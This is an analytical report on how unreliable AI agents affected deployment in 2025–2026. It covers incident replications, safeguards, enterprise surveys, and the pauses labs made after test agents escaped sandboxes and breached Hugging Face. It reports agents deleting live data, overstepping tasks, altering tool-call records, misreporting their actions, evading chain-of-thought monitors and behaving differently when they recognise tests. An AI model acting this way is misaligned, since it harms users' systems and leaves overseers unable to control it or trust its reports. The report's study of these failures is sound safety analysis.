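Another 23 reproduced only with older or weaker models, such as Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. In one of the original incidents, an agent used the wrong unit and gave away cryptocurrency worth $441,000. GPT-5.6 Luna didn't repeat that mistake in 60 further sessions. The researchers conclude that current models no longer make the mistakes in this group. For most of these mistakes, though, the evidence is 15 sessions without a failure, which would be unsurprising even if a model still failed 10% of the time.

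The researchers reproduced the remaining 16 incidents in later rounds, mostly after revising the test. They gave some agents more turns, and for other incidents they added a product detail that the original report had left out. They made the same changes to the controls, so the comparison stayed fair, but a test adjusted until the failure appears provides little evidence of how often that failure occurs.

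Twelve replications never reproduced the original incident. Seven of these involved destructive commands or cloud systems, as PocketOS did. Reports of such incidents usually include the final command but not the conversation and errors that led up to it. The rebuilt deletions mostly didn't recur in shipped products either. Codex and Claude Code each caused harm in 3 of 30 unattended sessions, all in the iCloud case. The models may have learned to avoid these deletions, or the tests may lack whatever led the original agents to make them.

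### Which safeguards worked in the replications

In Wang and colleagues' sessions, agents rarely recognized the danger before acting. The researchers had a model read 164 harmful sessions of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them, the agent had already seen evidence of the hazard, but it never named the hazard before taking the harmful step.

The researchers then tried adding warnings to the replications where each model failed most often. Without a warning, the models caused harm in at least 85% of these sessions. Adding a note after every tool result that stated both the hazard and its consequence cut this to 1 session in 40 for Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% for the other models. Repeating the user's rule left the rate at 67% to 80%. An agent like the one at PocketOS might therefore do better with a warning that a volume holds live customer data than with another sentence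 forbidding destructive commands, but someone has to know about the hazard to write the warning.

Asking the user for confirmation eliminated the harm. But the user in these tests was a program that approved only what the task required, whereas 86% of the people in Anthropic's planted-command experiment approved a dangerous command. Confirmation also hindered some work. GPT-5.6 Luna finished 7 of 27 tasks when it had to ask, compared with 94 of 234 without any safeguard. The other four models finished a larger share of their tasks with confirmation than without it, but those comparisons mix different tasks, so they aren't evidence that asking helped.

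Limits outside the model, such as narrower credentials and spending caps, reduced the share of sessions in which harm occurred to between 2% and 5%. These limits don't depend on the user paying attention, and they are similar to the ones that would have protected PocketOS.

### Benchmarks of harmless tasks

Incident reports cover only failures. A benchmark gives agents a fixed set of tasks and records how often they fail, so it also counts successes. Wang and colleagues cite a review of 40 agent safety benchmarks, which found that most test risks from outside the agent.

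Several newer benchmarks test for overeager actions in response to harmless requests. Overeager-Gen tests whether coding agents go beyond the scope of an ordinary task, and BLIND-ACT tests for similar behavior in agents that operate a computer. SABER inspects the state of a software project after the agent has finished, so an agent can't pass just by claiming success.

ROGUE-AI's replications provide comparable figures. In the nine based on incidents where an agent had gone beyond its task, the five models caused harm in 21% to 45% of sessions, depending on the model. In the ten based on incidents where an agent had acted on the wrong target, they caused harm in 17% to 21%. In the eight based on incidents where an agent had broken an instruction, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol never caused harm, while the other three models did in 23% to 30% of sessions. A model can therefore follow explicit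 rules well and still overstep when no rule covers its next action.

These figures come from a known number of attempts, but the tasks are deliberately difficult. A benchmark built to provoke overeager actions will record more of them than a user would see in a normal week. It is useful for comparing two models, or one company's models over time, but much less useful for estimating how many databases agents will delete next year.

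### Why more incidents need not mean worse agents

The number of incidents can rise while agents become safer. Suppose agents delete ten databases in a million sessions one year and twenty in four million sessions the next. The risk per session has halved even though the number of deletions has doubled.

Wang and colleagues counted about five incidents a month in 2025 and about 14 a month in 2026, an increase of roughly 160%. The spread of coding agents on GitHub suggests that use also grew quickly, which could account for much of the rise.

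Some of the sevenfold monthly rise in incidents without an attacker may come from AI companies disclosing more about their own tests. Of the 90 incidents without an attacker, 62 harmed someone in practice, and nearly all the others came from vendors' evaluations. Companies published several reports on their tests in 2026, including those on the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. A company that investigates its agents more thoroughly adds to the count even if the agents haven't changed.

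Other counts differ widely because they draw on different sources. The Agent Incident Registry has 487 records, of which 92 are safety failures without an attacker. Hasan and Biswas searched 16,586 problem reports about coding tools on GitHub and found 547 safety failures. Calculating a risk per session from any of these totals would require knowing how many sessions people ran.

Reporting is also selective. Crane's post attracted attention because his customers couldn't find their bookings and the agent wrote a striking confession. Salomon and colleagues described two agents that similarly deleted temporary tables, but with no lasting effect, which would hardly have made the news. Companies may also keep embarrassing deletions quiet, and a user whose agent denies the harm may never learn what caused it. Well-known products get more coverage. Anthropic's were involved in 53 of the 199 incidents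 and OpenAI's in 50, which the researchers attribute to the size and openness of their user bases.

The rising incident count supports the weak form of the reply in the dispute over deployment, because people kept using agents while reports of harm accumulated. But it can't show whether use grew partly because agents became safer.

Some reports also blame an agent for something it may not have done. In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge* from November to 2027 because the finished edit had disappeared. A Tom's Hardware headline, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, attributed the loss to an AI agent. The claim came from unnamed sources who told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had given an agent access to its server.

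TV4 first said it knew nothing about an AI agent, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. TV4's program director then denied that an agent had acted independently. Later the same day, TV4 said its investigation had found human error at Mastiff, "not AI". The Tom's Hardware article reports this finding beneath its headline.

Some doubt remains about the broadcaster's answer because it has kept the details private. Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* treats the role of AI as disputed. But nobody has produced evidence that outweighs the investigation. Wang and colleagues classed the story as contradicted by its source and left it out of their count.

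Mistakes this serious were rare. Of the 253 incidents in their collection, they found two that conflicted with the sources and seven that they could not confirm. Another 76 needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name.

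## Where unreliability held agents back in companies, 2025 to 2026

Incident counts cover agents already in use. They leave out agents that a company rejected after testing or kept away from anything they could damage. Such decisions would contradict the strong form of the reply, that trustworthiness has no effect on how agents spread.

### How many companies were scaling agents

Between 2025 and 2026, the use of agents grew mainly at large companies. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that the consulting firm McKinsey ran in May and June, with 1,719 respondents in 97 countries. At organizations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% of respondents said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organizations, the share stayed at about 22%.

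In their report on McKinsey's previous survey, Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025) defined scaling as expanding the deployment and adoption of agents within at least one business function. This is a modest standard, since a bank would meet it by extending a help-desk agent from one office to five, even if no other department had an agent. In 2026, no more than 12% of respondents reported scaling agents in any single function.

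Most of the growth seems to have come from companies already testing agents. The share of large organizations using no agents fell only from 30% to 27%, while the share experimenting or running pilots fell from 43% to 33%.

Only 37% of respondents to McKinsey's survey credited AI with any effect on their organization's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same as the 39% in 2025. The question covered every kind of AI, including chatbots, which more companies have scaled, so the result doesn't show that agents were failing. One in five respondents said operating costs had limited their organization's use of AI, and about one in ten said so of agents. McKinsey published no matching figure for unreliability, so its survey doesn't show how much growth unreliability prevented.

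One survey result hints that safeguards and expansion go together. McKinsey looked separately at the 6% of respondents who attribute at least 5% of earnings to AI and describe its value as significant. In most business functions, they were more than three times as likely as the others to be scaling agents, and they were also much more likely to be working to prevent unauthorized or unintended actions. This is consistent with the speed-up claim, but a company with more agents also has more reason to worry about what they do, and the group included only 92 respondents.

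### What companies' agents were doing

McKinsey's survey measures how widely agents are used, not how autonomously they act. In its February 2026 study of autonomy, Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on its models. These agents use the models through Anthropic's API, a service that lets one program use another.

Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, and no other field made up more than a few percent. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a required approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude made these classifications. Anthropic checked them against its own data where it could, but privacy rules kept its staff from reading the customers' data.

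About half of the calls Anthropic sampled came from work other than software, so press coverage such as The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* exaggerated the concentration in software. Because Anthropic sampled individual calls rather than agents, a programming agent that edits files hundreds of times counts for far more than an agent that answers a question with two lookups. Software's share of all deployed agents could therefore be well below half.

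The 0.8% figure has a similar problem. If an agent makes 49 lookups and then emails a customer on each job, only 2% of its calls are irreversible, but every job ends with an irreversible action.

People were also less involved in harder tasks. On the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, 87% of calls had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. If so, some companies gave agents more freedom on long tasks because close supervision was impractical, whether or not the agents had proved reliable.

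The safeguards are only weak evidence that companies distrust agents, since companies also restrict what their human employees can access. Anthropic couldn't see everything its customers did. A person may have later reviewed the work of an agent that seemed to act alone, and some of the riskiest calls were probably tests with no real consequences.

Anthropic concluded that there was a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. It cited an estimate by METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. A company whose agent fails half of its longest jobs has a good reason to keep checking on it. Anthropic, by contrast, earns more if customers check less and run agents longer.

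### Production agents that stop after a few steps

Developers who build agents for companies can better explain the restrictions. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. They focused on 86 survey responses about agents that had reached production or a pilot.

Of the 60 people who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. Research prototypes ran considerably longer. Developers seem to have tried giving agents more autonomy, then reduced it before real users depended on the agents.

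Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had also fixed the order of the work in advance. For example, one agent helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model decides how to carry out each step but can't skip or add steps. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked in a sandbox, where automated tests checked its changes before they went any further.

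Other teams limited the damage an agent's mistakes could do. An agent that investigates outages could write bug reports for engineers but couldn't change the live system. Another had the same access rights as the employee using it. Many teams released agents to their own staff first, because errors did less harm there and an expert was available to notice them. Neither Replit's agent nor the one at PocketOS could have deleted anything with read-only access.

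When Pan and colleagues asked what developers found hardest, 38% ranked core technical performance first, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. That category combines reliability with robustness and the ability to serve more users, so fewer developers may have ranked reliability alone first. Besides unreliability, teams cited the difficulty of the problem and the time users would have to wait as reasons for short runs.

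A newer model did not always help. Some teams had fitted their instructions and tests so closely to one model that a better one broke the agent, and they kept the old model running alongside the new one. A more capable model can therefore take a while to make a particular company's agents more dependable.

These teams had all deployed an agent, or at least started a pilot, despite its unreliability, but they gave up autonomy to do so. Pan and colleagues describe this as a deliberate choice of control over capability, which is hard to reconcile with the view that trustworthiness makes no difference. The sample probably understates the effect of unreliability, because a company that abandoned its agent before the pilot isn't among the 86. However, Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own networks and agent-related events, and the models their respondents used in 2025 were weaker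 than those available a year later.

### Agents that worked in trials but stayed out of production

In a smaller study from May 2026, *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson interviewed 16 people at 12 companies about software development. They found that some companies had gone further with agents in experiments than in daily work. In production, seven of the companies used nothing more advanced than assistants that help a programmer write, fix or explain code. Four gave agents bounded tasks, such as reviewing code or analyzing logs, and one ran several agents together under human direction. None let agents build or maintain whole systems by themselves.

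Four of the 12 had tried something more ambitious but had not put it into regular use. One company, which works under safety regulations, built a group of agents that breaks down the ways a product could malfunction, rates the severity of each and produces a table of safety requirements. Safety-related use requires a documented account of how a tool can go wrong, and the company couldn't write one for a system whose output varies from run to run. Another company used agents to search its product documentation but avoided using AI to write embedded code, the software built into a device, because its engineers found the results too hard to review and debug.

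These refused deployments are counterexamples to the strong form of the reply. In the safety case, though, the obstacle was that the company couldn't prove how the agents would behave, rather than a record of failures. An agent that made half as many mistakes would have faced the same requirement. For companies like this one, better methods of testing and documenting agents might speed up deployment more than a lower error rate would.

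Some obstacles had little to do with trustworthiness. Agents performed poorly on companies' private programming languages and internal definitions, which were scarce in their training data. Several companies also kept confidential data on their own premises, so they used smaller, less capable models than those in the cloud.

Twelve companies are too few to estimate how common such refusals are. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues chose participants through professional networks, relied on their accounts, and spoke to only one person at each of four large companies.

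### The cost of checking an agent's work

Several of the 12 companies described human review as a bottleneck because agents produce work faster than people can check it. Paying people to check an unreliable agent's work may therefore be affordable in a trial but too expensive at full scale.

*READY or Not* (2026), by researchers at Scale AI and two other institutions, measures how much human review agents need to meet a reliability target. The researchers set a target for an agent and its human reviewers together, look for the cheapest review arrangement that meets it, and then check that arrangement on cases they had set aside. They set a target of 76% for two systems that performed almost equally well without help, one of them at 72.5%. People had to review 39.2% of cases for one system and 29.6% for the other.

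For a company with 10,000 cases a month, that is 3,920 reviews or 2,960, a difference of 960. Yet the two would score nearly the same on a benchmark that measured only unaided work. The 76% target is also low, since about one case in four can still go wrong after review. That might be tolerable for first drafts of a report but not for payments.

Review costs could plausibly explain the speed-up claim. A company with no objection in principle to an unreliable agent may still find that reviewers cost more than the agent saves, and deploy it once fewer cases need review. The same company might appear in a survey as having canceled a project over cost.

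### Changes to live systems without human review

In the summer of 2026, companies appeared to become more cautious about letting agents change live systems. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports two surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat. Among respondents whose organizations deploy autonomous agents, the share that allowed some production changes after automated tests alone, or were building toward this within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

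A change this large within a month is suspicious. VentureBeat surveyed separate groups of self-selected readers and panel members, and the August group of 140 included more people with the final say over AI purchases. Plumb points out that the share also fell among those decision-makers, from 88% to 61%, so this difference can't explain the whole drop. But the two groups probably differed in other ways. Reported use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, and companies rarely adopt software that quickly.

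The 56% also combines the 32% that already allowed some unreviewed changes with the 24% that were still working toward it. The total could therefore fall because companies dropped their plans, even if none took permissions away from a working agent. Spending priorities hardly moved, and in both months about 30% of respondents expected human review to grow more than any other area of reliability spending.

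In the August survey, 61% of respondents whose organizations test agents before release reported that an agent or other language model feature had passed internal tests and then failed in front of customers within the past year. A company with that experience might reasonably want a person to approve changes even when the automated tests look good. Anthropic itself left auto mode optional for Enterprise accounts in August.

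Even if the drop was real, most of these organizations still allowed unreviewed changes or intended to. Those that already allowed them did so only for particular low-risk agents or changes.

### Canceled and scaled-back projects

Surveys of canceled projects disagree so widely that none can be taken as a general rate:

- In June 2026, *AI Rollback* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI, gave a figure of 18% for organizations that had rolled back or abandoned AI initiatives after quality failures and adoption problems. It came from the company CambrianEdge.ai.
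- Digital Journal's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* (2026), published the same week, put the share of enterprises that had rolled back a customer-facing agent at 74%.
- TechRadar's *'Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data'* reported that 54% had abandoned agent projects because their business value was unclear. That survey was by SnapLogic, which sells software for connecting companies' data.

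Much of the disagreement may come from how the questions were worded. A company that switches off a customer service agent one afternoon and restores it the next day has rolled it back but not abandoned it. Vendors also tend to find causes that suit their products, as SnapLogic did when it blamed poor data foundations.

In SnapLogic's survey, nine in ten respondents said they trusted the output of agents or would trust it, and 77% gave agents full or extensive access to data and systems or would do so. People were apparently canceling projects that they trusted, which is evidence against the view that distrust is what stops agents. Still, "unclear business value" can include unreliability. *Custo, risco e falta de controle* (2026), an account in the Brazilian business magazine Exame of companies reining in their agents, points out that the promised savings shrink if a person still has to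 review the result.

The best-known figure on cancellations is a forecast by the research firm Gartner, which predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value and inadequate risk controls. In May 2026, Gartner also predicted that 40% of companies would demote or shut down autonomous agents after discovering governance failures in production. Unreliability is at most part of the explanation in each forecast.

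Exame also reports that companies "demote" agents, to use Gartner's word. Many companies that suspend an agent keep it as an assistant, which suggests actions and leaves the decision to a person. Others confine it to a closed task, such as sorting internal support requests. In both cases, a survey would still count the company as using agents.

Shiva Varma, an analyst at Gartner, told companies that banning agents entirely delays work and encourages teams to set up agents on their own. A company may then officially ban agents while its teams use them without supervision, which is closer to what we would expect if the reply is right.

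Meta is the clearest example of a named company scaling back its plans for AI agents. According to Dalmacija Danas' *Velike kompanije požurile zamijeniti radnike umjetnom inteligencijom*, a Croatian summary of a Guardian report, Meta reduced its plans to cut jobs and expand the use of agents after employees spent more and more time fixing technical and security problems. Meta builds its own models and has plenty of money and engineers, so neither cost nor lack of skill is an obvious alternative explanation. But the account is secondhand and doesn't include the number of agents Meta had planned or kept.

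The same article cites a survey by the accounting firm Ernst & Young in which 36% of senior executives responsible for AI at large companies reported AI-related incidents, whose consequences included lost data and financial damage. McKinsey found that 40% of large companies were scaling agents in the same year. Failures were evidently common at large companies while their use of agents grew, as one would expect from the weak form of the reply.

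### Who pays when an agent fails

Companies have a financial reason to limit agents' autonomy, because the liability caps in OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms leave customers to bear most of a large loss. Replit promised Jason Lemkin a refund, but Hua and colleagues describe this as a matter of its chief executive's goodwill.

A customer who does make a claim may struggle to prove it. The vendor often holds the agent's logs, so the customer has to get the evidence from the company it is claiming against. The agent's own record may also be wrong. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which found that in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed, OpenAI's agents had altered what their tool calls returned.

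Hua and colleagues propose insurance meant to deal with both problems, in which a vendor backs a promise about its agent with a deposit. The vendor records the promise and the payout on a blockchain, a shared ledger that it can't alter afterwards. While the agent works, the software signs a record of each tool call and sends the customer a code that would reveal any later tampering. To make a claim, the customer posts a bond, which discourages baseless claims. The customer wins the claim if the vendor doesn't hand over the records within three days or if the records don't match the codes.

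In their email assistant example, the vendor deposits 1 ether, a cryptocurrency, and pays 0.1 ether for each breach. The deposit covers ten claims, and further claims have to wait until the vendor adds money. The payout is also fixed in advance. In PocketOS's case, a rule against destructive actions without permission might have triggered a payment, but the amount would not have depended on the cost of a weekend without bookings.

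The scheme works only for rules that a program can check, such as "email only the people on this list." Many costly mistakes by agents break rules that a program can't check, such as "delete only what the user no longer needs." In tests, the checks also flagged about 7% of runs that contained no violation, so a vendor offering this cover would have to budget for some claims it didn't owe.

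## When AI laboratories held back their own agents, July to December 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also held back some of their own agents. They paused training and testing, limited access to some abilities and, in one case, canceled a release. Most of these decisions followed incidents in which agents gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers during testing.

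These measures affect deployment differently. Pausing training delays future models but leaves current products on sale. Limiting access prevents most customers from using a particular ability, and canceling a release means no customer gets the model.

| Company and date | Measure | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced August 18 | Pause in training | Two weeks, though the largest run waited until August 28 |
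| Anthropic, announced August 31 | Pause in outside cyber tests and riskier training | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September 3 | Limit on access to GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities | Still in force, and tighter, in November |
| OpenAI, September 20 | Pause in training, testing and internal use | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September 28 | Canceled release of GPT-6.1 Astra | A successor came out on November 17 |

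### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models. The agents got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Their assigned tasks did not include attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the breach mainly to an unreleased research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

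OpenAI was slow to realize that its agents had breached Hugging Face. It found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they no longer worked, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

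On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, published a 91-page analysis. OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That left out the period when the problem developed. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company said the behavior behind the breach had emerged in May and judged it a failure of alignment as much as of security.

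In a July post, OpenAI had described an internal model with a similar tendency. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox. The same persistence helps an agent finish long jobs for customers, so OpenAI couldn't simply train it away.

The models in the July tests had reduced safeguards. OpenAI claims in its technical report that its product guardrails would have detected the attack as unsafe. If so, the breach is better evidence about what OpenAI's models might do without those guardrails than about the agents customers were using. The difference in safeguards also helps explain why OpenAI restricted its research before restricting any product.

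### The pauses in August

Right after the breach, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters on jobs where they could execute code. OpenAI later conceded in a post that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research."

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them to find weaknesses and expand monitoring. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and tests had resumed by the time of the announcement, but the largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI wanted more evidence that its safeguards worked and its models were aligned before going ahead with it. It restarted that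 run on August 28.

According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, so it was changing its rules while deciding whether its models met them.

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three similar incidents, in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. A mistake in an outside company's test environment had given them internet access. Five days later, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during one of the institute's tests, in which the model was supposed to have internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models in all these tests were running without cyber safeguards.

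Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By August 31 it was ready to resume testing, with stricter containment, more monitoring and new rules for outside testers. It was also moving 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. The reassignment presumably slowed work on some products, though nobody has published an estimate.

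Neither company withdrew agents from its customers in August. Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code two weeks after disclosing the incidents. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, since the models in the cyber tests lacked that safeguard. The August pauses therefore had little immediate effect on how many people used agents or how much autonomy those agents had.

### What OpenAI released and withheld with GPT-6 Astra

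On September 1, OpenAI announced that its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines that level as the ability to find unknown security flaws and ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had received this rating.

The release went ahead two days later. A limited set of organizations got the model on September 3, and OpenAI extended it to Business customers and subscribers to its more expensive Pro plans the next day, according to *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026). A week after the launch, it was available in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the service developers use to build on OpenAI's models.

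OpenAI gave only vetted users in its Daybreak program access to the version with the fewest restrictions on cyber work. Futurum Group's market analysis *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that Anthropic and Google had similar programs, so businesses could not buy any of the three companies' strongest cyber abilities off the shelf.

This limit is rather weak evidence about whether Astra is trustworthy. An agent that obeys its user perfectly would still be dangerous if that user were a criminal. OpenAI could restrict Astra's cyber abilities for this reason alone, while letting far more people use the same model to edit code or fill in forms.

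OpenAI presented Astra as more trustworthy than its predecessor for ordinary work. It had used what it learned from the Hugging Face breach to build a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond its authorized target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI told customers that they could therefore delegate tasks with more confidence. Futurum Group also cites a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra produced about half as many serious alignment warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol.

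The speed-up claim predicts that a wide release will follow a measured improvement, as Astra's did. However, OpenAI did not say it would have held Astra back if the model had done badly on the new test. Competition or the model's greater ability might have been reason enough to release it.

In other tests, the AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI also warns in its *Safety overview* that Astra could evade monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. OpenAI saw this mostly when it had instructed the model to evade them, and it maintained that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions overall. Even so, companies that rely on such monitors to catch overeager agents would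 be less protected if an agent could hide its intentions.

### The September pause

On September 20, an OpenAI research agent got onto the internet from a training environment that was supposed to be offline. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, Mint reports. OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

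The pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI resumed training and internal use on October 1 but did not announce the details until October 23. (A syndicated report in NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the original incident to September 2, which doesn't fit an 11-day pause ending on October 1.)

Before it resumed training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it had patched software, tightened network restrictions and improved its monitoring. OpenAI also barred internet access during training of its most advanced models.

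Like Replit's separate databases, these changes made the environment safer but did not necessarily make the models less likely to try to leave it. OpenAI considered the changes sufficient to resume training, but on October 22 two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood, reported several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems. By then, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

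OpenAI continued to release products while its training was paused. At its developer conference on September 29, it upgraded its cheaper Sol model to GPT-6.1, a day after news that it had canceled the larger model of the same generation.

### The canceled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October. The model was meant to handle harder tasks with less human help. On September 28, the company confirmed that it would not release the model.

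Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorized scope and telling users what it had done. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on evaluations of both. In some tests it continued without asking permission, used outside tools when that could be unsafe, or misreported its actions. It was not the model involved in the September 20 incident.

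The same model, GPT-6.1 Astra, gave up on difficult tasks less often than earlier models, a problem OpenAI calls "model laziness." *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and safety. For example, an agent that lacks permission to read a file can ask the user or look for another way to get the contents. Training that rewards it for overcoming obstacles may encourage it to look for another way.

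This cancellation is stronger evidence than any of the pauses against the strong form of the reply. OpenAI had a more capable agent and a planned release date, but said it would not sell the agent because of its overeager behavior and misleading reports. These are failures of trustworthiness in the ordinary sense, unlike the risk of a criminal misusing Astra's cyber abilities.

The decision may have been easier than it looks, though. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so OpenAI still had a new flagship to sell. It had also disclosed the September incident only three days before, and another embarrassing failure would have been especially damaging. A company with an older product and no recent incident might have released the same model.

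### What changed before GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI said it would investigate why the model had got worse and keep refining the underlying system, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. On November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a new version of Sol. The canceled model had been due in October, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for an Astra upgrade than OpenAI had planned.

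thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a newsletter's critical reading of the system card, quotes OpenAI's main findings. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those involving agents' work. It was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on that work. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring for misaligned behavior and strengthened the containment of models during internal training and testing.

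The order of events favors the speed-up claim. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1, which had become worse at staying within its authority, then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But these results don't compare the new model with GPT-6.1, so they don't show how much OpenAI had improved on it. GPT-6.2 Astra also did worse than GPT-6 Astra on at least one measure of honest reporting, even though misleading reports were one of the two problems Jain had cited for canceling GPT-6.1.

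OpenAI may have applied a fixed standard, roughly the reliability of the previous flagship. If so, correcting the canceled model's faults only made the next release come sooner. Or OpenAI may have accepted slightly less candid reports in exchange for better work. It hasn't published a numerical threshold that would show which it did.

The tests may have become less informative. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing evaluations, and it was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. A model that behaves well because it has recognized a test may behave differently in deployment, so thezvi argues that similar scores could mean that safety is getting worse. The same doubt applies to the fall from 48% to zero that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra, which thezvi also considers highly aware of evaluations.

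OpenAI also had commercial reasons for a November release. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the model came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI promoted the new model as more capable and more efficient at professional work, and claimed it had beaten Anthropic's most powerful model on one benchmark at a fraction of the cost.

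According to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*, subscribers to ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans could use the new model in ChatGPT Work and Codex from the first day, and developers paid 20% less for it than for GPT-6 Astra. The lower price will make it hard to tell whether any later growth in use came from trust in the model. OpenAI planned to offer the version that refuses fewer cyber requests only to a smaller, separately approved group called Daybreak Red.

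## Whether the record shows that agents spread regardless of trustworthiness

People kept buying agents they knew to be faulty, which seems to support the view that agents spread whether or not anyone makes them trustworthy. But some companies refused agents they didn't trust, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which seems to support the claim that making agents trustworthy speeds up their spread. Both can happen in the same market because users differ in how much they could lose if an agent fails.

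### A similar dispute over chatbots in 2023

In 2023, people in AI safety argued about whether alignment work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had sped up the commercial use of chatbots. Critics held that training models on people's judgments made AI systems more useful and profitable, and so brought dangerous abilities closer. Paul Christiano, who had helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, answered them in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023).

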